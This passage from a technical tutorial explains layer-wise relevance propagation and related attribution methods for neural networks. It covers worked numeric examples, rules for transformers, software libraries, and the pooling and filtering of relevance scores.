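The scores are much larger than the output because positive and negative relevance both grow as they are propagated toward the inputs. The absolute values sum to 15 in the hidden layer and to 45 across the shares passed to the inputs. In a deep network this could happen at every layer, which may be why the best values of α and β depend on depth. According to Montavon and colleagues, α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image network, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

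Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, describe the maps from α = 2 and β = 1 as sharp and able to show contradicting evidence, but acknowledge that no single rule suits all models and data. A user therefore has to report the rule along with the map, because the same network and input can give x₃ a score of −14 under one rule and 0 under another.

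### Four steps in code

Programs compute a layer's relevance in four steps:

1. *Forward.* Compute the sums z from the layer's inputs, using the weights that the rule calls for.
2. *Divide.* Divide each neuron's relevance by its sum, which gives s = R/z.
3. *Backward.* Send s back over the same weights, which gives c.
4. *Multiply.* Multiply c by the layer's inputs.

For the first layer of the worked network, the steps give:

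| Step | Basic rule | α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of (h₁, h₂, h₃) | (9, −4, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Forward: z | (3, 4, −5) | (4, 5, 1) |
| Divide: s | (3, −1, 0) | (1.25, 0, 0) |
| Backward: c | (4, 2, −5) | (1.25, 1.25, 0) |
| Multiply: relevance of (x₁, x₂, x₃) | (4, 6, −5) | (1.25, 3.75, 0) |

The third step of the basic rule produces the gradient, which matches the proof. For α = 1 and β = 0, the program first sets all negative weights to zero, which is correct as long as none of the layer's inputs are negative. For α = 2 and β = 1, it runs the four steps once with only the positive weights and once with only the negative weights. The results are (2.5, 4.5, −2) and (−5, 0, 10), and twice the first minus the second is (10, 9, −14).

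Neural network software already has fast functions for the forward and backward steps, including for convolutional layers. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, shows that programmers who use these functions don't have to write separate code for each type of convolution. Alber also warns that a program can split the same network into layers in several ways, and that different splits may produce different maps.

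### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon, Bach and colleagues acknowledge that the early propagation rules were mostly heuristic. Their deep Taylor decomposition gives a reason to set α = 1 and β = 0. A single Taylor expansion of a whole network needs a good root point, which is hard to find. They instead expand each neuron's relevance separately, as a function of the layer below, which makes a root point easy to find.

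The argument assumes that a neuron's relevance equals its value times a positive constant c, that biases are zero or negative, and that the values from the layer below are not negative, as after a ReLU. The relevance then behaves like a ReLU neuron with all the original weights multiplied by c. One reaches a root point by lowering the inputs that raise the neuron's value, all by the same proportion, until its relevance is zero. The other inputs don't change, so they get no relevance.

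In the worked network, the output reaches zero when h₁ falls from 3 to 4/3 and h₂ stays at 4. Multiplying this change of 5/3 by the slope of 3 gives h₁ a relevance of 5. Dividing that relevance by h₁'s value of 3 gives c = 5/3. h₁ reaches zero when x₁ falls from 1 to 0.25 and x₂ falls from 3 to 0.75, while x₃ stays at 1. Multiplying the changes in x₁ and x₂, 0.75 and 2.25, by c gives 1.25 and 3.75, the same scores as the alpha-beta rule.

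The argument is weak where it treats c as constant. If h₁ rises from 3 to 4 while h₂ stays at 4, the relevance of h₁ rises from 5 to 8 and c rises from 5/3 to 2. Samek, Montavon and colleagues argue that c is approximately constant because two nested sums weaken its dependence on any one neuron. This is plausible for a wide layer but not for a layer with three neurons. At the root point (0.25, 0.75, 1), the example network's actual output is −2.5, not 0. The argument therefore justifies each local step under an approximation, but it does not show that the finished map is a Taylor expansion of the network.

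Other root points lead to other rules, mainly for the first layer, where inputs may be negative or bounded. If the inputs can take any value, choosing the nearest root point gives a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights. In the first layer of the worked network, this rule gives each input 1.67. Another rule uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values. For a range from 0 to 3, it gives (0.83, 2.5, 1.67). The score of x₃ is now positive because x₃ could have been as high as 3, which would have lowered h₁. Both maps still sum to 5.

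Montavon, Bach and colleagues tested these first-layer rules on images of two handwritten digits side by side. They trained a network with 400 hidden neurons to return 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity analysis assigned considerable relevance to the empty border of the image. A Taylor expansion of the whole network at the nearest root point lost much of the total relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition conserved the total and gave no negative scores, as the theory predicts for this one-layer network, but its maps were somewhat blurred.

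The maps also change more smoothly than those from the gradient. In the earlier example where x₂ falls from 0.51 to 0.49, gradient times input changes from (4, 1.02, −5) to (5, 0, −5). With α = 1 and β = 0, the relevance propagation map changes from (0.013, 0.007, 0) to zero, which matches the small change in the output.

### Where conservation fails

Relevance is most often lost to biases. With the earlier bias of 1 at h₁, which raises the output to 8, the relevance of h₁ is 12. The bias supplies a quarter of the sum at h₁, so under the basic rule it absorbs a quarter of the relevance, the same 3 that gradient times input leaves unexplained. A program can restore the total to 8 by spreading the missing 3 evenly over the inputs, which gives a map of (5, 7, −4), or by leaving the bias out of the denominator, which gives (5, 9, −6). Neither choice follows from the network's calculation. A program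 can also count the bias as an extra input and report its relevance separately, which keeps the total at 8 without assigning the bias's share to any pixel.

The epsilon rule loses some relevance by design. The alpha-beta rule can also create relevance when β is above zero and a neuron has no negative contributions. For the input (1, 3, 0), the output is 12 − 2 = 10, and α = 2 with β = 1 gives h₁ a relevance of 20. None of the inputs lowers h₁, so it passes back 40 with no negative share to subtract. The resulting map is (20, 10, 0), which sums to 30, three times the output. The formula divides zero by zero when computing the negative share for h₁, and a program that treats the result as zero will not report an error.

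Max-pooling layers need their own propagation rule. Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to the largest value, while Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing it in proportion to the values. If the values are 5, 4, 1 and 0 and the relevance is 10, the first rule gives (10, 0, 0, 0) and the second gives (5, 4, 1, 0). Both conserve the total, but the proportional rule avoids a jump when two values change places. For networks that will need explaining, the tutorial recommends zero or negative biases, average-pooling or sum-pooling layers instead of max-pooling layers, and few fully connected layers, because fully connected layers tend to spread relevance over too many neurons.

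### Rules for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, have several parts that the older rules do not cover. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token collects a weighted sum of "value" vectors from other tokens. The network computes these attention weights from the input by comparing "query" and "key" vectors and applying a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1.

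In an ordinary layer the weights are fixed, so all the relevance of a product goes to the neuron's value. In an attention layer both factors depend on the input. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2, but gradient times input assigns 2 to each factor, for a total of 4. Gradient times input has the opposite problem in normalisation layers, which rescale each token's numbers to a standard size. Doubling the input to such a layer hardly changes its output, so the method assigns the input almost no relevance in total.

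*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, later known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants. All the relevance of the product of attention weights and value vectors therefore goes to the value vectors. This conserves the total relevance, but the queries and keys get none, even though they determine how much each token receives from the others.

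In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) also send relevance through the attention weights. They split the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so each factor in the example gets 1. In normalisation layers, they pass relevance unchanged through the rescaling step. For the softmax, they use a Taylor expansion at the actual input and let a hidden bias absorb the remainder. They justify the bias by noting that a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

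The amount absorbed can be large. If a softmax has inputs of 2 and 0, and its outputs have relevance 1 and 0, the rule passes only 0.24 back to the inputs. The token scores therefore need not sum to the model's output, although Achtibat and colleagues count the absorbed part as preserved. Earlier methods forced strict conservation at the softmax and were subject to the instability described above. In a test with a question about Mount Everest, two such rules produced scores of around 10¹⁵, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

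To compare methods, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens or image patches one by one, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. The larger the gap between the two resulting curves, the better the ranking. For question answering they checked how often the top-ranked token lay in the correct answer. Some of their results were:

| Method | Image network ViT-B-16 (gap) | Llama 2-7b on Wikipedia (gap) | Mixtral 8x7b, question answering (accuracy) |
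|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP with the epsilon rule | 2.53 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| CP-LRP with the gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

The gamma rule adds γ times the positive contributions to the basic rule, so it lies between the basic rule and the rule with α = 1, β = 0. With γ = 1, it gives (2.0, 4.6, −1.6) for the worked network. On the image network, the gamma rule accounts for nearly all the improvement over the older CP-LRP, and the new softmax rule adds little. The new rules matter much more for Mixtral, which has extra softmax and product steps that send each token to specialised parts of the network.

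Later work has questioned several of these choices. When relevance is split equally between the factors of a product, each factor's share depends on how the multiplication is grouped. If a program computes (u × v) × w, u and v each get a quarter of the relevance and w gets half. If it computes u × (v × w), u gets half, although the result is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) contrasts the equal split with CP-LRP and reports cases where relevance differs from leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one input is removed.

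*Revisiting LRP* (2025) finds that existing methods also lose relevance in Transformers, which need extra signals, called positional encodings, to represent the order of the tokens. These methods ignored the relevance of the encodings, which violates conservation and omits what the order contributed to the prediction. The paper proposes rules that include the relevance of these encodings.

Researchers have not settled on one way to treat attention. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists CP-LRP and a newer method, DAVE, among those that keep the attention weights fixed, and AttnLRP as one that does not. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's token scores to reduce false statements by models that handle both images and text. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to forecasting models and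 averages the absolute scores over many examples. The averages measure each input's general importance, but they no longer add up to any prediction.

### Software

The main library for transformers is LXT, which comes from the AttnLRP group and supports language models and image transformers. According to LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the project is under active development, and relevance propagation is patented and free only for personal and scientific use. LXT offers a slow version that follows the formulas literally and a fast one that changes the gradient at a few layers and multiplies the result by the input. The fast version uses an approach from *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

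Several other packages are built around one rule per layer. Zennit is a package for PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework. Its *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains how to assign rules to layers and convert some layers to a standard form beforehand. Zennit also includes the backward ReLU of deconvolution, so users can compare deconvolution with relevance propagation in one program. Captum, a general explanation library for PyTorch, has a relevance propagation class that accepts custom rules. Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* describes the same four steps for the Julia programming language.

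Relevance propagation has usually needed a new rule for each new type of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this with DynamicLRP, which works on the basic operations that the software records when it computes gradients. If the information needed to divide an operation's relevance is not yet available, DynamicLRP records the pending calculation as a "promise" and completes it further back in the network. The method does not need separate code for each model, but someone still has to choose how each basic operation divides its relevance.

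## Summing scores over groups of inputs

Adding up the scores of the worked network within group A (x₁ and x₂) and group B (x₃) gives these results for the input (1, 3, 1):

| Method | A | B | Total | Meaning of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 20 | 25 | 45 | squared length of the gradient |
| Simple Taylor expansion | 10 | −5 | 5 | output |
| Deconvolution | 5 | −3 | 2 | none |
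| Guided backpropagation | 6 | −3 | 3 | none |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 10 | −5 | 5 | output |
| Relevance propagation, α = 1, β = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | output |
| Relevance propagation, α = 2, β = 1 | 19 | −14 | 5 | output |

Only sensitivity analysis gives B a higher score than A. All the other maps favour A, but its score ranges from 5 to 19.

### The procedure

Pooling takes three steps:

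1. *Choose the groups.* Each input should belong to exactly one group. If groups overlap, some scores count twice, and if an input has no group, its score is missing from the total. Everything outside the groups of interest can form a group of its own, such as "background".
2. *Choose how to combine the scores.* The usual choice is the sum. Alternatives include the mean, the sum of absolute values, the largest absolute value and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares.
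3. *Report each group's share of the total.* For a sum, this is the group's score divided by the sum of all scores.

The total score stays the same when we sum the scores of colour values into pixel scores, pixel scores into object scores, and object scores into one score for the whole image.

Shares are easiest to read when no score is negative. Sensitivity analysis gives A 44 percent and B 56 percent. Simple Taylor expansion gives A 200 percent and B −100 percent, which is correct but confusing. These shares mean that A contributes 10 and B contributes −5 to an output of 5.

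### What the totals mean

The total for sensitivity analysis does not indicate the size of the output, but the shares show how much each group contributes when the inputs move a short distance along the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. The changes to A produce 44 percent of the rise and the change to B produces 56 percent. For a step of length 0.1, the output rises by 0.67, with 0.30 from A and 0.37 from B.

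These shares depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose someone measures x₃ in a unit half as large, so that its value is 2 instead of 1, and halves its weights to keep the output the same. The gradient for x₃ changes from −5 to −2.5, so B's score drops from 25 to 6.25 and A now has the larger share. Gradient times input is unaffected, because 2 × (−2.5) is still −5. The choice of units rarely matters for pixels, which all have the same unit, but it does matter for a table of patients' ages, body weights and blood pressures.

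For simple Taylor expansion, the group scores depend on the root point. With the earlier root point (1, 3, 2), group A scores 0 and group B scores 5, instead of 10 and −5. If the network has biases, their terms can form a separate group.

The totals of deconvolution and guided backpropagation do not scale with the output. For the input (1, 3, 0), the output doubles to 10, but with a starting signal of 1 both maps stay the same, so their totals remain 2 and 3.

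Relevance propagation splits the output among the groups, but each group's share depends on the rule. For example, among rules not in the table, the gamma rule with γ = 1 gives A 6.6 and B −1.6, while the rule with squared weights in the first layer gives A 3.33 and B 1.67. The tutorial's tick for pooling therefore means only that the group scores are shares of the output, and two researchers who use different rules can get different shares.

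### Colour channels

The smallest group in common use is a single pixel's red, green and blue values. Montavon and colleagues add the three scores, while Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute derivative. If the scores are 3, −2 and −1, the sum is 0 and the pixel looks blank on the heatmap, but the largest absolute value is 3, which makes the pixel look important.

Both heatmaps are useful because one shows that the pixel has no net effect on the output, and the other shows that the network responds to its colour. A network that detects red objects may well produce such scores, because it compares the red value with the green and blue values.

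### Object against background

In the study that uncovered the copyright tag on the horse photographs, Bach and colleagues used pooling to measure how much a classifier relies on an object's surroundings. Their outside-inside ratio compares the average relevance of pixels outside the object's bounding box with the average inside it:

μ = (sum of relevance outside / number of pixels outside) / (sum of relevance inside / number of pixels inside)

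A ratio of 1 means that a background pixel gets as much relevance on average as a pixel in the box. They computed the ratio for each class in the Pascal VOC 2007 photograph collection. They had trained the neural network on large crops of each photograph, without using the boxes, to see whether it would learn to use the surroundings.

The Fisher vector model generally had higher ratios than the network. Its ratios were especially high for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water or sky. It also relied heavily on context for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which share indoor scenes. Its ratios were low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, and Bach and colleagues suggest that a street does not help a classifier tell these three apart. The ratio for sheep was also low, because the model recognised sheep by the texture of their wool, which lies inside the box.

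The ratio is useful alongside accuracy because models with similar accuracy can rely on different parts of an image. For boats, the network's average precision was 77 percent and the Fisher vector model's was 71 percent, but the Fisher vector model's relevance lay mostly on the water below the boat. The researchers expected that model to do much worse on boats out of the water, although they did not test this.

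The network used the least context for aeroplanes, birds, sheep, dogs, cars, cats and television monitors. It beat the Fisher vector model on all seven, by 5 to 35 percentage points. This fits the idea that a better classifier needs less context, but the evidence is weak because the network also won by 21 points on potted plants, which are not among the seven.

The ratio compares averages, so it can be low even when most of the relevance lies outside the box. Suppose an object fills 10 percent of an image and the ratio is 0.5. The background has nine times as many pixels as the object and half the average relevance per pixel, so it has 4.5 times as much relevance in total, or 82 percent of the image's relevance. Finding how much of the score comes from the object requires the sums instead.

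Bounding boxes are also imprecise. In an example from Bach and colleagues, an aeroplane taking off is slanted, so much of its box is sky, and relevance on that sky counts as relevance on the aeroplane.

Negative scores cause another problem. The researchers describe the ratio as a measure of positive relevance, but their formula includes negative scores. In one of their sheep examples, the Fisher vector model gave positive relevance to the grass and negative relevance to a human face. Both are part of the background, so their scores partly cancel in the average, and the model seems to use less context than it does. The ratio can also be negative, which makes it hard to interpret. If A is the object and B the background, the worked network has a ratio of 0 with α = 1 and β = 0, but −1 with the basic rule and −1.47 with α = 2 and β = 1.

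### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification* (2016), Sturm, Bach and colleagues trained small networks to recognise which movement a person was imagining. Five people imagined moving their right hand or a foot, and five others imagined moving their left or right hand. Each trial had 301 time points and up to 118 electrodes, so a relevance map had up to 35,518 scores.

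To make these maps readable, Sturm and colleagues averaged each electrode's scores over time and drew the results on an outline of the head. In trials that the network classified correctly and confidently, relevance was concentrated in small areas where neuroscientists would expect activity from imagined movement. In wrong or uncertain trials, some relevance lay at the back and front of the head. The researchers suggest that visual activity and eye movements had influenced the network in those trials.

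They also averaged the maps over all trials of a class. For the person whose maps they show, the averages closely resembled the patterns found by an established method, common spatial patterns, which finds the combinations of electrodes that best separate two kinds of trial. That method describes a whole class of trials, whereas relevance propagation can produce a map for one trial or even one moment in it.

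Averaging and summing rank the electrodes in the same order here because every electrode has 301 time points. Multiplying an electrode's average by 301 gives its share of the output. Both methods discard timing, so an electrode that supports the decision early in the trial and opposes it later can score near zero.

The maps look plausible, but Sturm and colleagues judged them by eye and show only a few examples. The maps also explain fairly weak classifiers, since the networks were less accurate than the standard method for eight of the ten people.

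### Words and sentences

A language network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The individual numbers mean nothing to a reader, so text explanations nearly always need pooling. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to use relevance propagation on text. Its network sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics and classified 80 percent of the posts correctly. Each post had up to 400 words, with 300 numbers per word, so pooling the scores for each word reduced up to 120,000 scores to 400.

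For relevance propagation, Arras and colleagues added up each word's 300 scores. For sensitivity analysis, they took the squared L2 norm of the word's gradient, which is the sum of the 300 squared derivatives. Both choices preserve the method's total. Arras and colleagues also spread each neuron's bias evenly over its inputs, so the words' relevance scores still add up to the output.

The pooled relevance scores keep their sign, while sensitivity scores are never negative. In a post about space, the word "ride" got strongly negative relevance for topics other than motorcycles. Sensitivity analysis gave it a small positive score, so a reader could not tell that the word counted against those topics.

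Replacing the squared L2 norm with the plain L2 norm did not change the order of the words, so a test that deletes words in order of their scores gives the same result for both. But the choice mattered when the scores were used as weights to combine the embeddings of a post's words into one vector. Posts on different topics formed fairly distinct clusters with the squared norm, while the clusters partly overlapped with the plain norm. Squaring increases the contrast between words, since norms of 1 and 3 become weights of 1 and 9.

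In a follow-up, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, measured how much information this kind of pooling loses. They again made one vector per post, either by multiplying each word's whole embedding by its pooled score or by multiplying each of the 300 numbers by its own score. They then tried to predict the topic of half the posts from the most similar posts in the other half. The results for their best network were:

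| Weights | One score per word | One score per number |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 78.5% | 80.8% |
| Sensitivity analysis | 77.7% | 79.9% |
| Word statistics (TF-IDF) | 68.2% | – |
| No weights | 62.1% | – |

Pooling lowered performance by about two percentage points, a small loss compared with the advantage over word statistics. The researchers expect the separate scores to help most with words that have several meanings, because they show which part of the embedding was relevant.

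Researchers still pool embeddings in this way for much larger models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) computes each token's importance in a Llama model as a dot product with the token's embedding, multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) measures how much one sentence influences another by averaging the scores for all pairs of tokens between them. Averaging prevents a long sentence from ranking high just because of its length, but it doesn't measure the sentence's total contribution. If a sentence of 5 tokens has a total score of 10 and a sentence of 20 tokens has a total of 20, the longer one contributed more, but the shorter one has the higher average.

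### Sum, norm or maximum

The way of combining scores can decide which group comes out ahead, even when the map stays the same. For the worked network's gradient, (4, 2, −5), the options give:

| Combination | A | B | Larger in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | −5 | A |
| Mean | 3 | −5 | B |
| Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | 6 | 5 | A |
| L2 norm | 4.47 | 5 | B |
| Squared L2 norm | 20 | 25 | B |
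| Largest absolute value | 4 | 5 | B |

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested several of these options on text classifiers for which they knew which tokens mattered. They took two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, and added texts in which made-up tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, the label depended on a single token. In the others, it depended on two tokens appearing together or on their order.

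They trained two kinds of model on this data: BERT, a transformer, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. These models classified at least 99.7 percent of the texts with planted tokens correctly, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important ones. A good method should rank them at the top, and Bastings and colleagues measured what fraction of them it found there. Across the nine combinations of collection and shortcut, the fractions were:

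| Way of scoring a token | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Sum of gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |

For BERT, switching from the mean to the L2 norm turned a poor method into a nearly perfect one. Cancellation probably explains much of the difference. A token with the gradient (8, −8) has a mean of 0 and an L2 norm of 11.3, while one with the gradient (1, 1) has a mean of 1 and an L2 norm of 1.4. The L1 norm did as well as the L2 norm, since it also prevents cancellation.

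The norm was not always best. For the LSTM, gradient times input found every planted token in the single-token version, and the mean beat the norm by 0.59 to 0.37 on Wikipedia comments with a single planted token. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

Gradient times input did poorly on BERT even though it pools by summing, the only option that preserves the total. The cause may be BERT's normalisation layers rather than the pooling. Gradient times input is unreliable for such layers, and no pooling method can correct the resulting scores. A norm can help a developer find a suspicious token, but unlike a sum, it can't show how much of the output comes from that token or whether the token counts for or against the label.

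The choice has already misled researchers. Bastings and colleagues cite another study from 2021 that averaged gradients in this way and found planted tokens in only 12 to 13 percent of cases, a low rate they attribute to the averaging.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) ran a similar test on images. They paired computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The network should base its answer on the sphere, so most of the relevance should lie there. For each explanation method, they tried ten ways of combining a pixel's three colour scores and kept the best.

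They judged the maps by two measures. Mass accuracy is the object's share of all the relevance in the image. For rank accuracy, they counted the pixels on the object, say 400, and checked what fraction of the 400 highest-scoring pixels lay on it. The average results for questions about a single object were:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 |
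| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 |

When combining scores across colour channels, the largest absolute value gave the best rank accuracy, while the squared L2 norm gave the best mass accuracy, in some cases after negative scores were set to zero.

The success of the squared norm may partly be an artefact of the measure. Suppose one pixel on the object scores 3 and three background pixels score 1 each. The object has half the total relevance, but after squaring it has 9 out of 12, or 75 percent. Squaring favours whichever region has the highest scores, without adding any information about the network. It leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, so it cannot improve rank accuracy.

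For the gradient, Arras and colleagues got the best mass accuracy by squaring the derivatives and then taking the squared norm, which sums their fourth powers. In the worked network, A's share is 55 percent with absolute values, 44 percent with squares and 30 percent with fourth powers. The 0.85 for relevance propagation also comes from squared scores, so it does not mean that 85 percent of the network's output came from the object.

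The researchers report only the best combination for each method, so readers cannot tell how much the choice mattered. They also chose each combination on the same questions they used for the results above. Samek helped invent relevance propagation, which performed best, although every method got the same tuning.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares ways of pooling attention weights, which are not one of the five methods but involve the same choice of how to pool scores. The mean and the maximum agreed moderately well, with one explaining between 67 and 96 percent of the variation in the other. Attention rollout, a third option that follows attention through successive layers, explained at most 5 percent of the variation in either of them.

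Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should report the assumptions behind every heatmap. They organise attribution methods around five choices, including the reference point and the conservation rule. The method for combining scores is not one of the five, but these experiments are a good reason to report it too.

### Errors to watch for

Scores with opposite signs can cancel when summed. If x₂ and x₃ form a group, simple Taylor expansion gives the group 6 − 5 = 1, while x₁ alone gets 4. The group looks unimportant, although its two scores are the largest in the map in absolute value. The sum correctly gives the group's net effect, but one can also report the sum of absolute values, here 11, to show that the group contains strong effects that cancel.

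*Behind the [MASK]* (2026) uses this approach for a model that detects dementia from text. For each type of token, it reports the average score and the average absolute score over all occurrences. If the average is near zero but the average absolute score is high, the token supports the diagnosis in some occurrences and opposes it in others. If both are near zero, the token has little effect in any of them.

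The sum of a group's scores tends to grow with the size of the group. If 500 object pixels have a score of 0.01 each and 10,000 background pixels have a score of 0.001 each, the object's total is 5 and the background's is 10. Norms and maxima also tend to grow, because a larger group has more chances to contain an extreme score.

This can happen without anyone choosing the groups. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* also explains a simpler classifier that counts words, so all occurrences of a word share one score. The word "she" was among the 20 most relevant words for medicine because it appeared 18 times in a single post.

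Spreading biases evenly across inputs has a similar effect. In the earlier bias example, the basic rule left 3 units of relevance unassigned. Even spreading gives 2 of them to group A and 1 to group B because A has more inputs.

Comparing a group's share of the relevance with its share of the inputs is a useful check. In the CLEVR-XAI images, the target object covers 2.6 percent of the pixels on average, so a map with the same score everywhere would have a mass accuracy of about 0.026. Deconvolution did badly with 0.18, but that is still about seven times the accuracy of the uniform map.

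Shares become extreme when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. For the input (1, 0.51, 1), the worked network's output is 0.02. Simple Taylor expansion gives A 5.02 and B −5, so A's share is 25,100 percent. At (1, 0.49, 1), the output is exactly zero, so the shares are undefined. Relevance propagation with α = 1 and β = 0 avoids extreme shares at the first input because none of its scores are negative. It gives A 0.02 and B 0.

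The outside-inside ratio has the same weakness if the scores inside the box nearly cancel. One image where this happens can distort the average for a collection. For example, if three images have ratios of 0.5, 0.6 and 40, two show little use of context, but the average is 13.7. The median, 0.6, is more representative.

Near-zero sums can also occur inside a model, before pooling. For the Fisher vector model, Bach and colleagues handled them with the epsilon rule with ε = 100, which produced the best heatmaps in their tests. Because that rule does not conserve relevance, a pooled score from these maps is not an exact share of the output.

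## Restricting a map to one neuron or feature map

Pooling works on a finished map, while filtering works earlier, on the backward signal as it travels from the output to the input. Researchers use "filtering" loosely for two different operations, which can produce opposite maps for the same neuron.

One operation starts the backward pass at a hidden neuron and shows which inputs excite it. The other starts at the output, lets only the chosen neuron's signal through, and shows how the inputs affected the output by way of that neuron. With gradient times input, the active neurons of the worked network get these maps:

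| Neuron | Started at the neuron | Sum | Started at the output and filtered | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 3, −1) | 3 | (3, 9, −3) | 9 |
| h₂ | (−1, 3, 2) | 4 | (1, −3, −2) | −4 |

The scores in a map started at a neuron add up to the neuron's value, while the scores in a map filtered to that neuron add up to its contribution to the output. Of all the inputs, x₂ excites h₂ the most. Because h₂ lowers the output, x₂ has the most negative score in the map filtered to h₂.

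### What excites a neuron and what it contributes

Zeiler and Fergus start at the chosen neuron. They set every other activation in its layer to zero, then propagate the remaining one back to the pixels. Springenberg and colleagues do the same with guided backpropagation. Montavon and colleagues use "filtering" to mean a different operation, which starts at the output.

A map started at a neuron can't show whether that neuron mattered for the prediction. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, a map started at a neuron that responds to text would highlight the text, although the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

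With gradient times input, the two maps for a single neuron differ only by a factor, the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron, which is 3 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. In a group of neurons, such as a feature map, this factor varies from neuron to neuron, so the two maps can have different shapes. Starting at h₁ and h₂ together gives (0, 6, 1), while filtering to both gives (4, 6, −5), because x₃ excites the pair slightly but lowers the output a lot.

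*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses both kinds of map and names each one. Its network reads 512 letters of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is in each of 12 cell types. A "class-conditional" map starts at the output for one cell type and passes through one feature map. An "activation-seeded" map starts at the feature map's activity, so nothing later in the network affects it. The researchers use class-conditional maps to find which DNA patterns a feature map contributes to the output for a given cell type.

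In the last convolutional layer of this network, the two kinds of map should look the same apart from scale and sign. The network averages each feature map over all positions, then multiplies the average by one weight per cell type, so every position gets the same factor. In earlier layers the factors vary with position, so the choice of map matters more.

### The masking procedure

Filtering a map takes four steps:

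1. *Forward.* Run the network on the input and record what the method needs, such as the neurons' values and the switches.
2. *Backward to the chosen layer.* Start at the output and carry the signal back to that layer, as for an ordinary map.
3. *Mask.* Multiply the signal at each neuron by 1 to keep it or by 0 to discard it.
4. *Backward to the input.* Continue with the remaining signal, using the same rules as before.

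A mask that restricts the map to a single neuron has a 1 for that neuron and 0s everywhere else in the layer. A mask for a feature map has a 1 at every position in it, and a mask for a set of neurons or feature maps has 1s for all of them. Using masks in two layers keeps only the paths that pass through a chosen neuron in each. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, credit the 2017 tutorial with the idea and build their own method on such masks.

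With the basic rule of relevance propagation, the signals at the hidden layer of the worked network are 9, −4 and 0. The mask (1, 0, 0) keeps only the 9 at h₁, which the rule divides into (3, 9, −3). The mask (1, 1, 0) keeps the signals of both active neurons and returns the full map.

The mask can come just before or just after the ReLU on the backward pass with the same result, because a signal of zero stays zero. But it must not change the forward pass. Setting a neuron to zero there is called ablation, and it measures how the output changes without that neuron. Without h₁, the output of the worked network falls from 5 to −4. This drop of 9 equals the sum of the filtered map only because the output neuron just adds its inputs. If the output also had a ReLU, it would fall only from 5 to 0, while the filtered map would still sum to 9.

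Restricting a map to a set of neurons is useful when several neurons respond to nearly the same thing. The DNA study sorts the feature maps of a layer into clusters with similar scores, then tests whether each cluster carries information about the cell types that is missing from the rest of the layer. If a cluster passes, the researchers keep the relevance of all its members and set the rest to zero. The tests selected 112 of the network's 352 feature maps.

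A simulation in the same study shows a limit of filtered maps. The researchers planted eight-letter patterns in random DNA and built a network with one feature map for each pattern. Some of these feature maps were shortcuts: they affected the network's output, but their patterns had no effect on the response the network was supposed to predict. The shortcuts' filtered maps showed patterns just as clean as those of the useful feature maps. In one run, five of the eight feature maps with the highest relevance were shortcuts. A filtered map describes how the network uses a feature, but other evidence is needed to show that this use is justified.

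### When filtered maps add up to the full map

If a user filters a map to each neuron of a layer in turn, the filtered maps should add up to the full map, because otherwise they are not parts of it.

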